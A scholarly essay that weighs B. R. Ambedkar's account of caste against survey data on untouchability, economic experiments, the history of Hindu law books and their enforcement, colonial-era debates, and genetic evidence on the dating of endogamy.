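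Akerlof's theory implies that a law or a mass pledge could end caste quickly by assuring people that others will stop too. But if Ambedkar is right, many people would refuse the pledge because they want to keep their place above someone. In Akerlof's model, the threat works so well that nobody ever carries it out, which doesn't fit the violence of actual caste relations. *Those who can't sort, steal*, a study of rural India, makes this objection after finding that caste prejudice accompanies rent-seeking (trying to take wealth from others rather than produce it). Research by Smriti Sharma that Hoff and Pandey cite found that violent crime against Dalits and Adivasis (members of India's tribal communities) rose between 2001 and 2010 where their living standards gained on those of the high castes. This looks like people defending a rank they value, although the violence could also come from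 disputes over land or jobs.

Caste may also last because its members insure one another. Ideas for India's *Social Identity* describes work by Mazzocco and Saini (2012), whose data were consistent with full insurance against bad years within a caste but not within a village. Members know who has suffered a loss and can punish those who take help but refuse to give it. On this account, anyone who leaves their caste gives up this insurance, and caste should weaken as banks, insurers and the state provide insurance instead. Neither Ambedkar's mechanism nor Akerlof's leads to that prediction.

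### Who admits to practising untouchability

If Ambedkar is right, contempt for Untouchables should extend beyond Brahmins. The India Human Development Survey of 2011–12, run by an Indian research council and the University of Maryland, allows a rough check. Interviewers asked 42,152 households whether any member practised untouchability. If the answer was no, they asked whether it would be a problem for a Scheduled Caste person (the official term for a Dalit) to enter the kitchen or use the utensils. *The Continuing Practice of Untouchability in India* (Thorat and Joshi, 2015) counts a household as practising untouchability if it answered yes to either question.

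| Group | Yes to the first question | Yes to either question |
|---|---|---|
| Brahmins | 44% | 52% |
| Other forward castes | 18% | 24% |
| Other Backward Classes (roughly, Shudra castes) | 26% | 33% |
| Scheduled Tribes (Adivasis) | 17% | 22% |
| Scheduled Castes (Dalits) | 11% | 15% |
| All households | 21% | 27% |

The combined figures are those in The Indian Express' *Biggest caste survey* (2014). Thorat and Joshi swap the totals for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes in their text, but their tables match the newspaper's figures. Lower figures in other reports, such as the 26% for Other Backward Classes in Mallick's *More than 40% of Brahmin households practice untouchability, OBCs second at 26%* (2020), come from the first question alone.

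A third of the Other Backward Classes admitted to practising untouchability, more than among the forward castes below the Brahmins. That fits Ambedkar's theory, but the order of the two groups reversed when Thorat and Joshi allowed for other differences between households. Compared with Scheduled Castes, the odds of the practice were then 2.2 times as high for Other Backward Classes, 2.8 times for forward castes and 6.5 times for Brahmins. Untouchability was most common at the top but also practised lower down, which is consistent with Ambedkar's theory but would also follow if lower castes merely copied Brahmin habits.

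Most households in every group except Brahmins denied practising untouchability, but many of the denials may be false. In the west of the country, only 13% of households admitted to it. Yet a study of 1,589 villages in the western state of Gujarat, which Hoff and Pandey cite, found that in more than 97% of them Dalits could not touch the water pots or utensils of non-Dalits.

The answers from Dalit households are the hardest to interpret. Some may refer to Dalit castes that shun other Dalit castes. Thorat and Joshi think it more likely that many respondents meant they obeyed the rules imposed on them, such as keeping away from certain wells. As evidence, they note that only 5% of Scheduled Caste households objected to a Dalit in the kitchen. But interviewers put that question only to people who had answered no to the first, so the 5% figure doesn't cover the 11% who answered yes. Even if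 everyone answered honestly, the share of Dalit households that practise untouchability against other Dalits could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

In the same survey, 5.4% of married women aged 15 to 49 said they were in an inter-caste marriage, a share no higher than in 2004–05, according to The Hindu's *Just 5% of Indian marriages are inter-caste*. This is consistent with both Ambedkar's and Akerlof's explanations, but also with a preference for marrying within one's own group that has nothing to do with rank.

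### Experiments on rank and cooperation

Experiments can separate these motives better than surveys can. In an experiment by Suanna Oh that Hoff and Pandey describe, rural day labourers were less willing to accept a job if it included even ten minutes of work associated with another caste. They were most reluctant when that caste ranked below their own, as Ambedkar would have predicted, even though they were poor and the work was paid.

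Other experiments fit Ambedkar's account less well. In ten north Indian villages, Hoff, Pandey and a colleague had pairs of men play a game in which both earned most if both cooperated, while a man who cooperated alone lost half his stake. By the last round, 73% of low-caste pairs were cooperating, compared with 32% of high-caste pairs. High-caste men were much less likely to try cooperating again after a failure, apparently because they took the loss as an insult. In separate choices about dividing money, high-caste men typically gave up income to get more than the other player, while low-caste men generally did not.

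So low-caste men could cooperate well when neither player's rank was at stake, and they cared less than high-caste men about coming out ahead. The first finding is compatible with Ambedkar's view, since he blames the fear of losing rank, not an inability to cooperate. The second fits poorly with his claim that every caste takes pride in being above another, unless pride in caste is quite different from pride in money.

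A third experiment, with more than 200 groups of three men in Uttar Pradesh, tested solidarity within a caste. One man could pay to punish a player who had cheated a member of his own caste. The extra penalty that low-caste men imposed on cheats averaged 4.6 rupees, against 8.8 for high-caste men, and the gap disappeared when the victim came from another caste. Hoff and Pandey suggest that high castes had long kept low castes out of temples and schools and stopped them holding large celebrations, depriving them of the means to build loyalty. Graded inequality would lead one to expect distrust between low castes, but this weakness within a single caste better fits Ambedkar's other explanation, that caste had disabled the people at the bottom.

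### Castes that moved up

The sociologist M. N. Srinivas described in *Religion and Society among the Coorgs of South India* (1952) how a low caste could rise within a generation or two by giving up meat and alcohol and adopting Brahmin rituals, a process he called Sanskritisation. This counts against Ambedkar's comparison, quoted by Hoff and Pandey, of Hindu society to a tower with many storeys and "no staircase". Manu knew that people tried to rise, since he treats a false claim to high birth as equal to killing a Brahmin (11.56).

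Srinivas said that such movement changed a caste's position but not the structure of the hierarchy. In the illustration above, two groups that exchange places also exchange scores, and the system still has as many winners and losers as before. Mobility may even strengthen the system, by giving an ambitious caste an easier goal than abolition and by requiring it to shun the castes it wants to leave behind. Thorat and Joshi offer two possible explanations for the high figure among the Other Backward Classes, Sanskritisation and competition with Dalits for land and other resources.

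Ambedkar could readily accept this. In "Castes in India" (1916), 36 years before Srinivas's book, he had argued that caste spread partly because other groups imitated the Brahmins.

### Did the lowest castes agree?

Ambedkar's best-known summary of caste exists in two versions. In his draft on the Hindu social order, he calls caste an ascending scale of hatred and a descending scale of contempt. The version Hoff and Pandey quote has "reverence" in place of hatred. People who revere those above them have accepted their own rank, while people who hate those above them may only be putting up with it.

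Anthropologists have argued over whether Untouchables accept the values of caste. Michael Moffatt, in *An Untouchable Community in South India* (1979), studied a Tamil village whose Untouchable castes ranked one another by purity. The higher castes' priests, barbers and washermen would not serve them, so they had created these roles among themselves, and they treated some groups as untouchable in turn. Moffatt concluded that they shared the values of the people who excluded them. His critics replied that people may copy an institution because others shut them out of it. Joan Mencher, who also worked in south India, had already argued that caste, seen from the bottom, looked like a system for exploiting labour. Robert Deliège found that Untouchables could accept caste in general while denying that they deserved their own place in it.

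Deliège's evidence includes the stories that Untouchable castes tell about their origins. As Hoff and Pandey summarise them, a caste typically held high rank until an accident or a trick brought it down. The tellers deny that they are impure and claim a higher place for their own caste, but they don't object to the hierarchy itself. This is close to Ambedkar's picture of people who want to rise without letting others rise with them. The attitude wasn't universal. Ravidas, a poet from a leatherworking caste who lived around 1500, imagined a city where nobody ranked second or third.

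In *Interrogating Caste* (2000), Dipankar Gupta argues that castes share no single ranking. Each has its own account of its worth and its own idea of who stands below it, and the order people observe in a village reflects who holds land and power. If he is right, Ambedkar was wrong to describe one agreed sequence of ranks, but his explanation of why caste lasts still holds up fairly well. When two neighbouring castes each claim the higher place, both believe they have a rank to lose, so disagreement over the order may leave even fewer groups willing to give up the hierarchy.

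### Alliances of the lower castes

Several lower castes can evidently find a common enemy, although Ambedkar said in 1936 that a general mobilisation against caste was impossible. Broad lower-caste alliances have won power. In Madras, the Justice Party, which spoke for non-Brahmins, took office in 1920. In Uttar Pradesh in 1993, a party based among Dalits and another based among the Other Backward Classes fought the state election together and formed a government.

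Both alliances broke between Dalits and the castes above them, as Ambedkar would have expected. M. C. Rajah, the leading Dalit in the Justice Party, left it in 1923, complaining that it neglected his people. The Uttar Pradesh coalition collapsed in 1995 amid violence between its two parties, and in 2007 the Dalit-led party won a majority by itself after courting Brahmins. Dalits have also divided among themselves. Madigas in Andhra Pradesh campaigned for decades against the share of reserved jobs and college places that went to Malas, another Dalit caste. In 2024 India's Supreme Court allowed states to subdivide the Scheduled Caste quota. The dispute between Madigas and Malas is over jobs and college places, and may involve little contempt.

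These alliances sought office and a larger share of public jobs. Castes can divide both among themselves while each still marries within itself and ranks other castes below it. Ambedkar's prediction was about an attack on caste itself, which no lower-caste coalition has yet made its programme in government.

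## Whether the law books governed Indian social life

Ambedkar bases his account of the caste order largely on law books. The graded fines, the marriage rules and the ban on Shudra wealth all come from Manu, and he usually writes as if Hindus had lived under these rules. A critic can accept his reading of every verse and still object that most people, in most times and places, ignored Manu. Many historians of Indian law accept much of this objection.

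### Enforcement, influence and justification

Both sides tend to run together three claims about how the texts mattered:

- Enforcement: kings and courts applied the texts as law.
- Influence: the texts shaped people's sense of what was proper, and so their customs, even where no judge consulted a book.
- Justification: the texts set down what Brahmins and their patrons wanted and gave reasons for it, whether or not anyone obeyed.

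Ambedkar's arguments depend on different claims about the law books. In "Philosophy of Hinduism" he judges an ideal, so he needs to show only that the Manusmriti justified caste and that Hindus hold it sacred. In *Annihilation of Caste* he argues that Hindus keep caste because the Shastras teach it, so he needs to show that the texts influenced what Hindus did. He needs the claim that the law books were enforced only when he defends the burning of the Manusmriti at Mahad by calling it a main source of the law then in force, and that claim need only hold for courts under British rule.

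Ambedkar never thought that Manu had created caste. In "Castes in India" (1916), he said that caste existed long before Manu, who codified the existing rules and "philosophised about it", and that preaching had not made the caste system and would not unmake it. Twenty years later he told reformers that the way to destroy caste was to destroy belief in the Shastras. The two positions are consistent if scripture explains why caste has lasted but not how it began. Even so, he attributed much less power to scripture in 1916 than he did later.

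### A literature for jurists

Manu tells the king to inquire into the laws of castes, regions, guilds and families, and to settle the law of each accordingly (8.41), so the king was not meant to rule by the book alone. Olivelle treats dharmashastra as the work of specialists reflecting on norms that mostly began in practice. Parts of the books read that way. Manu explains how a widow without a son may conceive one by her husband's brother, then condemns the practice (9.59–68), which is more like a scholar reporting a controversy than a ruler issuing an order.

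Donald Davis, in *The Spirit of Hindu Law* (2010), calls this literature a jurisprudence. He thinks it taught students how to reason about law, while villages, guilds, castes and temples made most of the law people encountered. In an earlier study of medieval Kerala, he compared the texts with the records of a Brahmin temple estate and found that local law included ideas from the texts but kept its own rules.

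Earlier scholars disagreed about how far the texts counted as law. In *The Classical Law of India* (1967), Robert Lingat held that a rule of dharma had authority as a statement of what was right, but that a court could enforce it only if custom had adopted it or the king had ordered it. J. Duncan M. Derrett, who taught Hindu law in London, thought the texts had a larger role, because learned Brahmins used them in disputes and gradually brought custom closer to them. Ludo Rocher denied that they were ever codes and saw them as collections of maxims first passed down by word of mouth. He cited Jean Venant Bouchet, a French Jesuit in south India, who reported in 1714 that judges there had no written codes and went by customs and sayings that everybody knew. Werner Menski, in *Hindu Law* (2003), argues that Hindus mostly regulated themselves through family and local opinion and that the state's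 law was marginal.

None of these scholars thinks that a king's officers routinely looked up Manu and imposed the fines in his eighth chapter. They differ mainly over how much Brahmin learning influenced local disputes. Little evidence survives from the first thousand years after Manu, because judgments written on palm leaf and cloth have perished. Neither the absence of these records nor the law books themselves can show whether courts followed the texts.

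### Inscriptions and kings of doubtful rank

A few surviving stone inscriptions record the law books in use. In 1118, under the Chola king Kulottunga I, the Brahmins of a settlement in the Tamil country consulted the law books to decide what work the Rathakaras, an artisan caste, were allowed to do. The Brahmins assigned the caste trades such as building and chariot-making. Derrett studied the inscription as a case of dharmashastra applied to a real caste. It is a good case, but the Brahmins were advising on a disputed status, and there is no record of what happened to a Rathakara who took up other work.

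Most inscriptions suggest that the law books did not govern social life. In *Precolonial India in Practice* (2001), Cynthia Talbot examined inscriptions from the Telugu-speaking country from about 1000 to 1650 and found that people rarely identified themselves by caste or, unless they were Brahmins, by varna. They preferred titles that indicated an occupation or a rank in the king's service. Some inscriptions of the Kakatiya dynasty, which ruled much of the region, place the kings in the fourth varna.

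Manu's rules about who could be king failed in practice. He tells a Brahmin not to live in a country that Shudras rule (4.61) and not to accept gifts from a king who is not a Kshatriya by birth (4.84). But Brahmins accepted land from the Kakatiyas and from many other kings of low or uncertain birth. The Puranas call the founder of the Nanda empire, in the fourth century BCE, the son of a Shudra woman, and historians still argue about the varna of the Mauryas, who overthrew it.

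The law books had more success as a standard of respectability. When the Maratha leader Shivaji, who had carved out a kingdom in western India, wanted a coronation in 1674, people remembered his great-grandfather as a tiller of the soil. According to Sabrang, Brahmins would bless the ceremony only if somebody could authoritatively declare him a Kshatriya, and Gaga Bhatta, a scholar from Benares, did so. Shivaji had to receive the sacred thread at the age of 44. The Caravan's *Shivaji's Quest for Hindu Validation* argues that the opposition "did not come from Brahmans as such", since Brahmins had served him as ministers and generals, but from the tenets of orthodox Hinduism. This is evidence of the law books' influence, because Shivaji already had the army and the forts, yet he spent heavily to satisfy a rule that nobody could have enforced against him.

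The certificate did not settle the matter. Around 1900, the palace priest at Kolhapur, a state that traced its origins to Shivaji, refused to perform Vedic rites for the maharaja Shahu, saying that Shahu was a Shudra. An essay in Mainstream Weekly reprints a long letter by Shahu to answer intellectuals who say that Brahmins can't have controlled a system with so many Shudra kings. The letter is one aggrieved ruler's account, but it shows that a Shudra could hold the throne while Brahmins still controlled its ritual status.

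### The Peshwas

The best Indian evidence that rulers enforced the law books comes from the Peshwas, the chief ministers of Shivaji's successors. From 1713 the Peshwas were Chitpavan Brahmins. They soon became the real rulers and governed from Poona until the British defeated them in 1818.

Ambedkar's first example of what caste meant is the treatment of Untouchables under the Peshwas. He writes that an Untouchable had to keep off the public street when a Hindu was coming, so that his shadow would not fall on the Hindu, and had to wear a black thread on his wrist or neck as a warning. In Poona he had to drag a broom from his waist to sweep away his footprints and hang a pot around his neck to spit in. Ambedkar names no source for these rules. The thread has a parallel in Manu, who says that Chandalas may move about by day "distinguished by marks at the king's command" (10.55). The Chinese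 pilgrim Faxian, who visited north India in the early fifth century, reported that Chandalas struck a piece of wood as they entered a town so that others could avoid them.

Official papers support the general picture. Chakravarti's *Caste, Gender and the State in Eighteenth Century Maharashtra* uses the Peshwas' own archive to show the state upholding caste. One order forbade Untouchables to approach the temple of the god Vithoba, under threat of punishment. The temple housed a shrine to Chokhamela, a saint who, like Ambedkar, was a Mahar. Hiroshi Fukazawa studied similar records in the 1960s and also concluded that the Maratha government actively maintained the caste order, deciding disputes over status and ordering penances.

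Two more cases in part 9 of *Annihilation of Caste* concern castes that tried to raise their status. The Sonars, or goldsmiths, called themselves Daivadnya Brahmins, folded their dhotis as Brahmins did and greeted people with "namaskar", a Brahmin salutation. Brahmins stopped this with the Peshwas' backing, and even persuaded the East India Company's president in Bombay to prohibit it there. This came very close to enforcing Manu's instruction that the king punish Shudras who adopt the marks of the twice-born (9.224), although Ambedkar doesn't cite the verse.

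Pathare Prabhu widows could remarry, and some members of the caste wanted to end the custom because Brahmins looked down on it. The Peshwas sided with those who wanted to keep it. Manu says that no rule gives a virtuous woman a second husband (5.162), so a Brahmin government was stopping people from adopting Manu's own standard. A jurist could reply that duties vary with rank and that the lower castes were welcome to lower customs. Even so, the Peshwas were protecting the distance between castes, and the text was useful to them only when it served that purpose. They also used their power against other Brahmins. Peshwa Madhavrao declared that the Saraswats were not entitled to be called Brahmins and gave their lands to Chitpavans.

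Merchants as well as Brahmins used the state in this way. Cherian's *Merchants of Virtue* shows that in the eighteenth century, merchants in the western kingdom of Marwar used lawsuits and alliances with the powerful to impose their own ideals of vegetarian food and bodily restraint. They recast "Hindu" as the opposite of "Untouchable". Royal orders enforced their preferences without needing a body of Brahmin law behind them.

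Villagers could also enforce caste rules without a state. In 1928 the *Times of India* reported rules that high-caste Hindus in some 18 villages of the Indore district had imposed on the Balais, an Untouchable caste. Balai women could not wear gold or silver. The men had to carry news of any Hindu's death to his relatives, however far away, and work for whatever a Hindu chose to pay. When the Balais refused, the villagers closed the wells to them and kept them off the paths to their own fields, and hundreds left for neighbouring states. Manu assigns Chandalas ornaments of iron (10.52), so the ban on gold and silver at least resembles a verse. Other cases that Ambedkar gives match no verse in Manu. At Chakwara in 1936, a crowd with sticks broke up an Untouchable's dinner party because he had served ghee, though their reasoning is close to Manu's complaint that a rich Shudra gives pain to Brahmins.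 Such resemblances are weak evidence that the book caused these acts, since medieval European towns also punished commoners for dressing above their station.

### A ranked code in Nepal

In 1854 Nepal's prime minister, Jang Bahadur Rana, issued a code for the whole kingdom, the Muluki Ain. It covered the courts, murder, caste, family property, purity and penance, and even widow-burning and witchcraft, as Khatiwoda, Cubelic and Michaels (2021), in *Mulukī Ain of 1854*, describe it. Gaenszle, in *The Mulukī Ain of 1854*, a review of their translation, calls it an early form of constitution and law code for a Hindu monarchy. According to the publisher's description of the standard study, by Hofer, in *The Caste Hierarchy and the State in Nepal*, it remained the main law of the land for nearly a hundred years. Its ranks were these:

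| Rank in the code | Examples |
|---|---|
| Wearers of the sacred thread | Brahmins, Thakuris, Chhetris |
| Alcohol drinkers whom nobody could enslave | Magars, Gurungs |
| Alcohol drinkers whom a master or the state could enslave | Bhotes, Chepangs |
| Impure people whose touch did no harm, but from whom others could not take water | Butchers, washermen, Muslims, Europeans |
| Untouchables, whose touch required purification with water | Smiths, leatherworkers, tailors |

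Penalties varied with the ranks of the people involved. Nepali Times' *Two books* points out that much of the code punished contact between groups, especially sexual contact. Brahmins escaped execution, as they do in Manu.

Nepal's legal code, the Ain, is the clearest case of a state enforcing graded inequality on the scale Ambedkar had in mind, but its content is not Manu's. It sorted hill peoples who have no place in Manu's four varnas by whether they drank alcohol and whether anyone could enslave them. Manu counted the Greeks as Kshatriyas who had fallen through neglect of ritual (10.43–44), while the Ain put Europeans beside butchers. *Codifying Hierarchy* traces the ranking partly to the medieval Khasa kingdom in western Nepal. Jang Bahadur's officials took from dharmashastra the principle that law should follow rank and applied it to the population they governed.

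### Manu in the British courts

The East India Company took over civil justice in Bengal in 1772. Its governor, Warren Hastings, required the courts to follow the Quran for Muslims and the Shastras for Hindus in disputes over inheritance, marriage, caste and religious practice. He wanted to avoid imposing English law on Indians. But the plan assumed that Hindus had a book of law comparable to the Quran that courts could apply everywhere.

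Since the judges could not read Sanskrit, the Company appointed pandits, or Sanskrit scholars, to tell them what the texts required. Hastings also had eleven pandits compile a digest, which Nathaniel Halhed put into English in 1776 as *A Code of Gentoo Laws*. William Jones, a judge in Calcutta, suspected the pandits of distorting the law to suit themselves and learned Sanskrit to check them. His translation of Manu appeared in 1794 and made the book famous in Europe.

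Manu's importance predates the British, though critics of Ambedkar sometimes infer that the British invented it. Indian scholars had written commentaries on Manu for about a thousand years before Jones was born, and Brihaspati had ranked Manu's authority above that of the other smritis. Jones did increase Manu's importance, and Ambedkar was repeating a European comparison when he called the Manusmriti the Bible of the Hindus.

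As cases accumulated, judges came to rely on earlier judgments, and the government dismissed the court pandits in 1864. By then the rules on inheritance came mainly from two medieval works, Vijnaneshvara's commentary on Yajnavalkya and, in Bengal, a treatise called the Dayabhaga. Custom also regained some of its authority. In 1868, the Privy Council, the empire's highest court of appeal, held that "clear proof of usage will outweigh the written text of the law". But proving a custom took money and witnesses, and a family that lacked either was judged by the texts.

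Manu's criminal law, which set penalties by caste, had no force in these courts. The Company at first kept the Islamic criminal law of the previous rulers, and the Indian Penal Code of 1860 applied to every caste alike. Varna did matter in family cases, because some rules applied only to the twice-born. For example, a ban on adopting a sister's son did not bind Shudras, so judges had to decide who was a Shudra, and their decisions could affect a family's property. Judges in Calcutta classed the Kayasthas, a caste of clerks and officials, as Shudras, while judges in Allahabad doubted that they were.

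When Untouchables claimed access to temples or water, courts usually asked what the custom was. In 1908 the Privy Council upheld the exclusion of the Nadars, a south Indian caste, from a temple at Kamudi. The caste Hindus of Mahad also relied on custom in their suit over the Chawdar Tank. The Bombay High Court finally ruled against them in 1937, ten years after Ambedkar drank there. It decided the case on custom rather than on the Manusmriti, finding that they had not proved an immemorial right to exclude Untouchables.

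### Did colonial rule make caste?

Nicholas Dirks sees a much larger colonial change. In *Castes of Mind* (2001), he argues that caste "as we know it today" is a modern phenomenon, produced by the encounter between India and British rule. In his account, Indians once had many overlapping identities, such as sect, village, lineage, occupation and service to a king, and colonial officials made caste the one that organised the rest, though they did not invent it.

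His evidence starts in Pudukkottai, a small southern kingdom whose rulers came from the Kallars, a caste the British later classed as criminals. Rank there depended on closeness to the king, who handed out land and honours. Brahmins were respected but did not determine rank. The British reduced such kings to figureheads and treated Brahmins as authorities on Hindu society. The census, which began across India in 1871–72, then recorded everyone's caste. In 1901 its commissioner, H. H. Risley, ranked castes by social precedence, and caste associations petitioned for a higher place.

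*Caste, state, and society*, a survey of the debate, explains how far this changed the field. In the 1960s, the anthropologist Louis Dumont had described caste as a hierarchy of purity with the Brahmin on top and the king below him. Historians who followed Dirks thought Dumont was describing caste after colonial rule had transformed it. If they were right, Ambedkar could have made a similar mistake, since he grew up with the census, the courts and Jones's translation of Manu.

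Other historians find that much of what has been attributed to British rule in the history of caste dates from earlier centuries. Susan Bayly, in *Caste, Society and Politics in India from the Eighteenth Century to the Modern Age* (1999), argues that caste spread and hardened as Mughal power declined. New rulers, warriors, scribes and merchants adopted marks of caste to secure their standing, and British rule then strengthened a change already under way. Sumit Guha's *Beyond Caste* (2013), which draws heavily on Maratha records, treats castes as bounded groups that political power had long shaped and policed. Norbert Peabody showed in 2001 that officials in Marwar were counting households by caste in the mid-seventeenth century, two hundred years before the British census.

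*Caste and its histories in colonial India* traces a tradition of conservative writing that set Brahmins against everyone else. It began in the Deccan sultanate of Ahmadnagar and circulated through Benares and western India in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. British officials then took it into their archives as authoritative knowledge, and non-Brahmins began to write against it. On this account, the colonial picture of caste was partisan, but its bias came from two centuries of Indian writing.

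Dirks's argument is strongest on politics, since the idea of a caste as a province-wide political unit with a counted population owes a great deal to the census. The argument is weaker on what Ambedkar cared about most. The Peshwas were already threatening to punish Untouchables who approached a temple before the British governed Poona, and Nepal, which Britain never ruled, ranked its whole population by law. A defender of Dirks could answer that both cases are late and that Jang Bahadur had toured London and Paris four years before he issued Nepal's code. Whether the lines between castes were firm in earlier centuries remains an open question.

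### What DNA can date

Genetics offers evidence on this that doesn't depend on Brahmins or census officials. When two populations intermarry, their children inherit long stretches of DNA from each. Every later generation shuffles the chromosomes and cuts the stretches shorter, so nearby genetic variants become less correlated at a steady rate. Researchers can measure this decline to work out how many generations have passed since the mixing. Priya Moorjani, a geneticist at Berkeley, explained the method in The Week's *Interview/ Priya Moorjani, University of California, Berkeley* (2026).

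Moorjani, Thangaraj and colleagues (2013), in *Genetic Evidence for Recent Population Mixture in India*, analyzed genetic data from 73 groups. Most Indians descend from two ancestral populations, one related to people in Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia, and the other with no close relatives outside the subcontinent. The two populations mixed between about 4,200 and 1,900 years ago. Mixture then became rare even between closely related groups, which the researchers attributed to a shift to endogamy.

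A larger study, *50,000 years of Evolutionary History of India* (Kerdoncuff, Skov and colleagues, 2024), found traces of that shift in people alive now. The team sequenced 2,762 genomes and measured how much of each person's DNA is identical on both copies of a chromosome because the parents shared an ancestor. The average was about 29 centimorgans (a unit of genetic distance), compared with about 6 in Europeans and East Asians. Recent marriages between cousins leave a few long identical stretches. More than 90% of the Indian total lay in short ones, so it came mainly from small founding groups whose descendants went on marrying one another. Earlier research had found that the Vysya, a trading caste of Andhra Pradesh, have a high frequency of a harmful variant that affects patients' response to anaesthesia. Eight of the 15 carriers in the new sample came from neighbouring Telangana.

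The geneticist David Reich, a senior member of the 2013 team, cites the Vysya as evidence against Dirks. In *Who We Are and How We Got Here* (2018), he argues that they must have married almost entirely within their group for two or three thousand years, because even a small, steady inflow of outsiders would have erased the genetic signature of their founders. The arithmetic supports his argument, since if 1% of the parents in each generation had come from outside, only about 37% of the group's ancestry would still go back to the founders after a hundred generations.

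Ambedkar had reached a similar sequence without any of this evidence, writing in part 5 of *Annihilation of Caste* that caste arose "long after the different races of India had commingled in blood and culture". He went too far when he added that a Punjabi Brahmin and a Punjabi Chamar (a leatherworking caste) come from the same stock. Both descend from the same ancestral populations, but Kerdoncuff and colleagues found that the proportions of that ancestry vary with caste as well as region.

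These dates are approximate. They mark when mixing took place, so endogamy could have begun at any time afterwards. They also depend on the assumed length of a generation. *Y-STR Haplogroup Diversity in the Jat Population Reveals Several Different Ancient Origins* cites an estimate by Basu and colleagues that upper castes turned to endogamy about 70 generations ago, and converts this to more than 2,000 years. Basu's team assumed 22.5 years per generation and arrived at about 1,575 years, which falls in the time of the Gupta empire. The same paper mentions another study that dates the start much later, around the foreign invasions of north India. Moorjani says that the subcontinent's heat destroys ancient DNA, so few old samples exist to check the dates. Mixing also continued longer in some places. Kerdoncuff and colleagues date an inflow of East Asian ancestry in the east of the country to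 about 520 CE.

Press reports have made the findings sound more decisive for one side or the other. Lalji Singh, one of the 2013 team, said in Asian Scientist's *Scientists Trace Effect Of Caste System On Indian Population Genetics* that the present caste structure arose "only relatively recently in Indian history". He was comparing it with the earlier period of mixing, so his remark does not support a colonial origin. Live Science's *Genetic Study Reveals Origin of India's Caste System* says that the Manusmriti explicitly forbade marriage between castes by about 100 BCE, which may lead readers to connect the book with the end of mixing. But Manu lets men marry into lower varnas, and Olivelle dates the text two or three centuries later. In parts of the south, the last detectable mixing is older than any likely date for Manu. Reich warned in The Caravan's *The Collision that Formed India*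 (2018) that geneticists are "prone to make elementary mistakes" when they write about history.

Genetic data also don't show how groups ranked. India's tribal peoples mostly married among themselves too, though they stood outside the caste order. A group can marry within itself for two thousand years while its rank rises and falls, so Dirks could accept all these results and still hold that colonial rule fixed the order of the groups. But he would have to give up any suggestion that the boundaries between them were loose.

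### How the claims fare

As far as anyone can show, Manu's code was never enforced as a whole. Some governments enforced parts of the order he describes, and the Peshwas and the Ranas did so with scholars in his tradition at hand. Ambedkar was half right about 1927. British Indian courts did apply dharmashastra to marriage and inheritance, mostly through later commentators, but the penalties that made Manu's book notorious had no force. The burning of the book at Mahad that year makes better sense as an attack on a symbol, which is how Ambedkar explained it eleven years later.

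There is good evidence that the law books influenced kings, jurists and castes that wanted to rise, since all of them spent money and effort to claim the texts' support. The evidence is much thinner for ordinary villagers, who could learn the rules of caste from their parents without hearing a verse of Manu. Endogamy in the south seems to come from something older than his book. Scripture may still have helped to keep caste in place later, but Ambedkar's causal argument needs evidence about what believers think, which inscriptions and DNA cannot provide.

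Hardly any historian disputes that the law books justified the social hierarchy, and that is enough to support Ambedkar's moral verdict on the ideal they set out. But if the books record what learned Brahmins wished, he is judging the ideal of those Brahmins. A Hindu potter whose ancestors never read the books can easily disown them and ask why Ambedkar calls them the potter's religion. Ambedkar would ask the potter whom his children may marry, who may draw water from his well, and where he thinks those rules came from.

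## Whether belief in scripture keeps caste in place

In part 20 of *Annihilation of Caste*, Ambedkar argues that Hindus keep caste because they are religious and their religion teaches it, and that caste will therefore last as long as they hold the Shastras sacred. A potter who has never read Manu might say that he learned his marriage rules from his parents, but Ambedkar would trace their rules to their religion. His argument is about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against it.

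### The argument of part 20

The reformers who had invited him to Lahore wanted to end caste through marriage between castes. Ambedkar agreed that nothing else would do it, because only a mixing of blood makes people feel that they are kin. He rejected two easier plans. Merging sub-castes might stop halfway and leave fewer, stronger castes. Shared dinners had not worked either, since many castes already ate together and were still castes. But he thought the reformers had never asked why so few Hindus wanted to marry out. His own answer has five steps:

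1. Most Hindus do not eat or marry outside their caste because doing so offends beliefs they hold sacred.
2. Caste is therefore "a notion", not a physical barrier like a wall, and destroying it means changing what people believe.
3. These beliefs come from the Shastras, which Hindus take to be the commands of divinely inspired sages.
4. People will not change their conduct until they stop believing that the Shastras are sacred.
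5. Arranging dinners and weddings before then is like "forced feeding", but Hindus who no longer hold that belief will eat and marry across caste without anyone telling them to.

Ambedkar says there can be "only one answer" to why Hindus don't marry outside their caste, which is their belief in the Shastras, but he does not compare this answer with any other. A Hindu might also keep caste because he fears expulsion, needs his caste's help in a bad year or wants to keep his rank above others. Ambedkar's claim is very strong, because it implies that caste should fade among people who do not believe in the Shastras and persist among people who do.

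### Habit, opinion, law and religion

Ambedkar tried to rule out other explanations in *The Rock on Which It Is Built*, a draft chapter published after his death. He asks why caste has lasted when similar groupings in other countries, including ancient Rome, have disappeared. He says people obey the rules of their society because of four sanctions: habit (the natural sanction), public opinion (the popular sanction), law and religion. He thinks habit and public opinion are too weak to sustain an institution unless law or religion supports them.

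Losing caste carried severe legal penalties. Under Manu, an outcast's relatives offered water for him as if he had died, and a slave woman kicked over a pot of water. After that, nobody could talk to him, sit with him or give him his inheritance (11.183–185). Ambedkar quotes Thomas Strange, a British judge, on a Bengal case of 1814 about whether a man had lost his caste and so his right to inherit. The man had drunk heavily, wounded several people, set fire to his adoptive mother's house and tried to kill her in other ways. The court's pandits found that only one of his offences, living with a Muslim woman, cost him his caste for good.

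Even so, Ambedkar argues that religion did more than law to keep caste in place, because Hindus seldom invoked the legal sanction and caste went on "without abatement" after the British ended that sanction with the Caste Disabilities Removal Act of 1850.

This is good evidence that caste did not depend on the courts, but it doesn't show that religion in particular sustained it. The Act protected the property and inheritance of people who lost caste. It did not stop castes from expelling members, and Strange says that the power to expel lay in the first instance with the castes themselves. A man expelled in 1860 kept his land but could still lose his friends, his customers and his children's marriages. Public opinion, like religion, therefore survived the Act. It was still strong enough in 2016 that the state of Maharashtra passed a law against social boycotts.

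Ambedkar's explanation of religion's power also depends on what people believe. Following the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, he says that a group punishes breaches of its religious beliefs more severely than other breaches because its unity depends on those beliefs. He adds that believers also police themselves, since they feel that nobody may touch or question what is sacred. Caste has this protection because the Vedas mention it, and the Vedas have the authority of both a written book and a revelation. Ambedkar thinks self-policing matters more than punishment by the group. Unlike punishment, it could not work on someone who had stopped believing.

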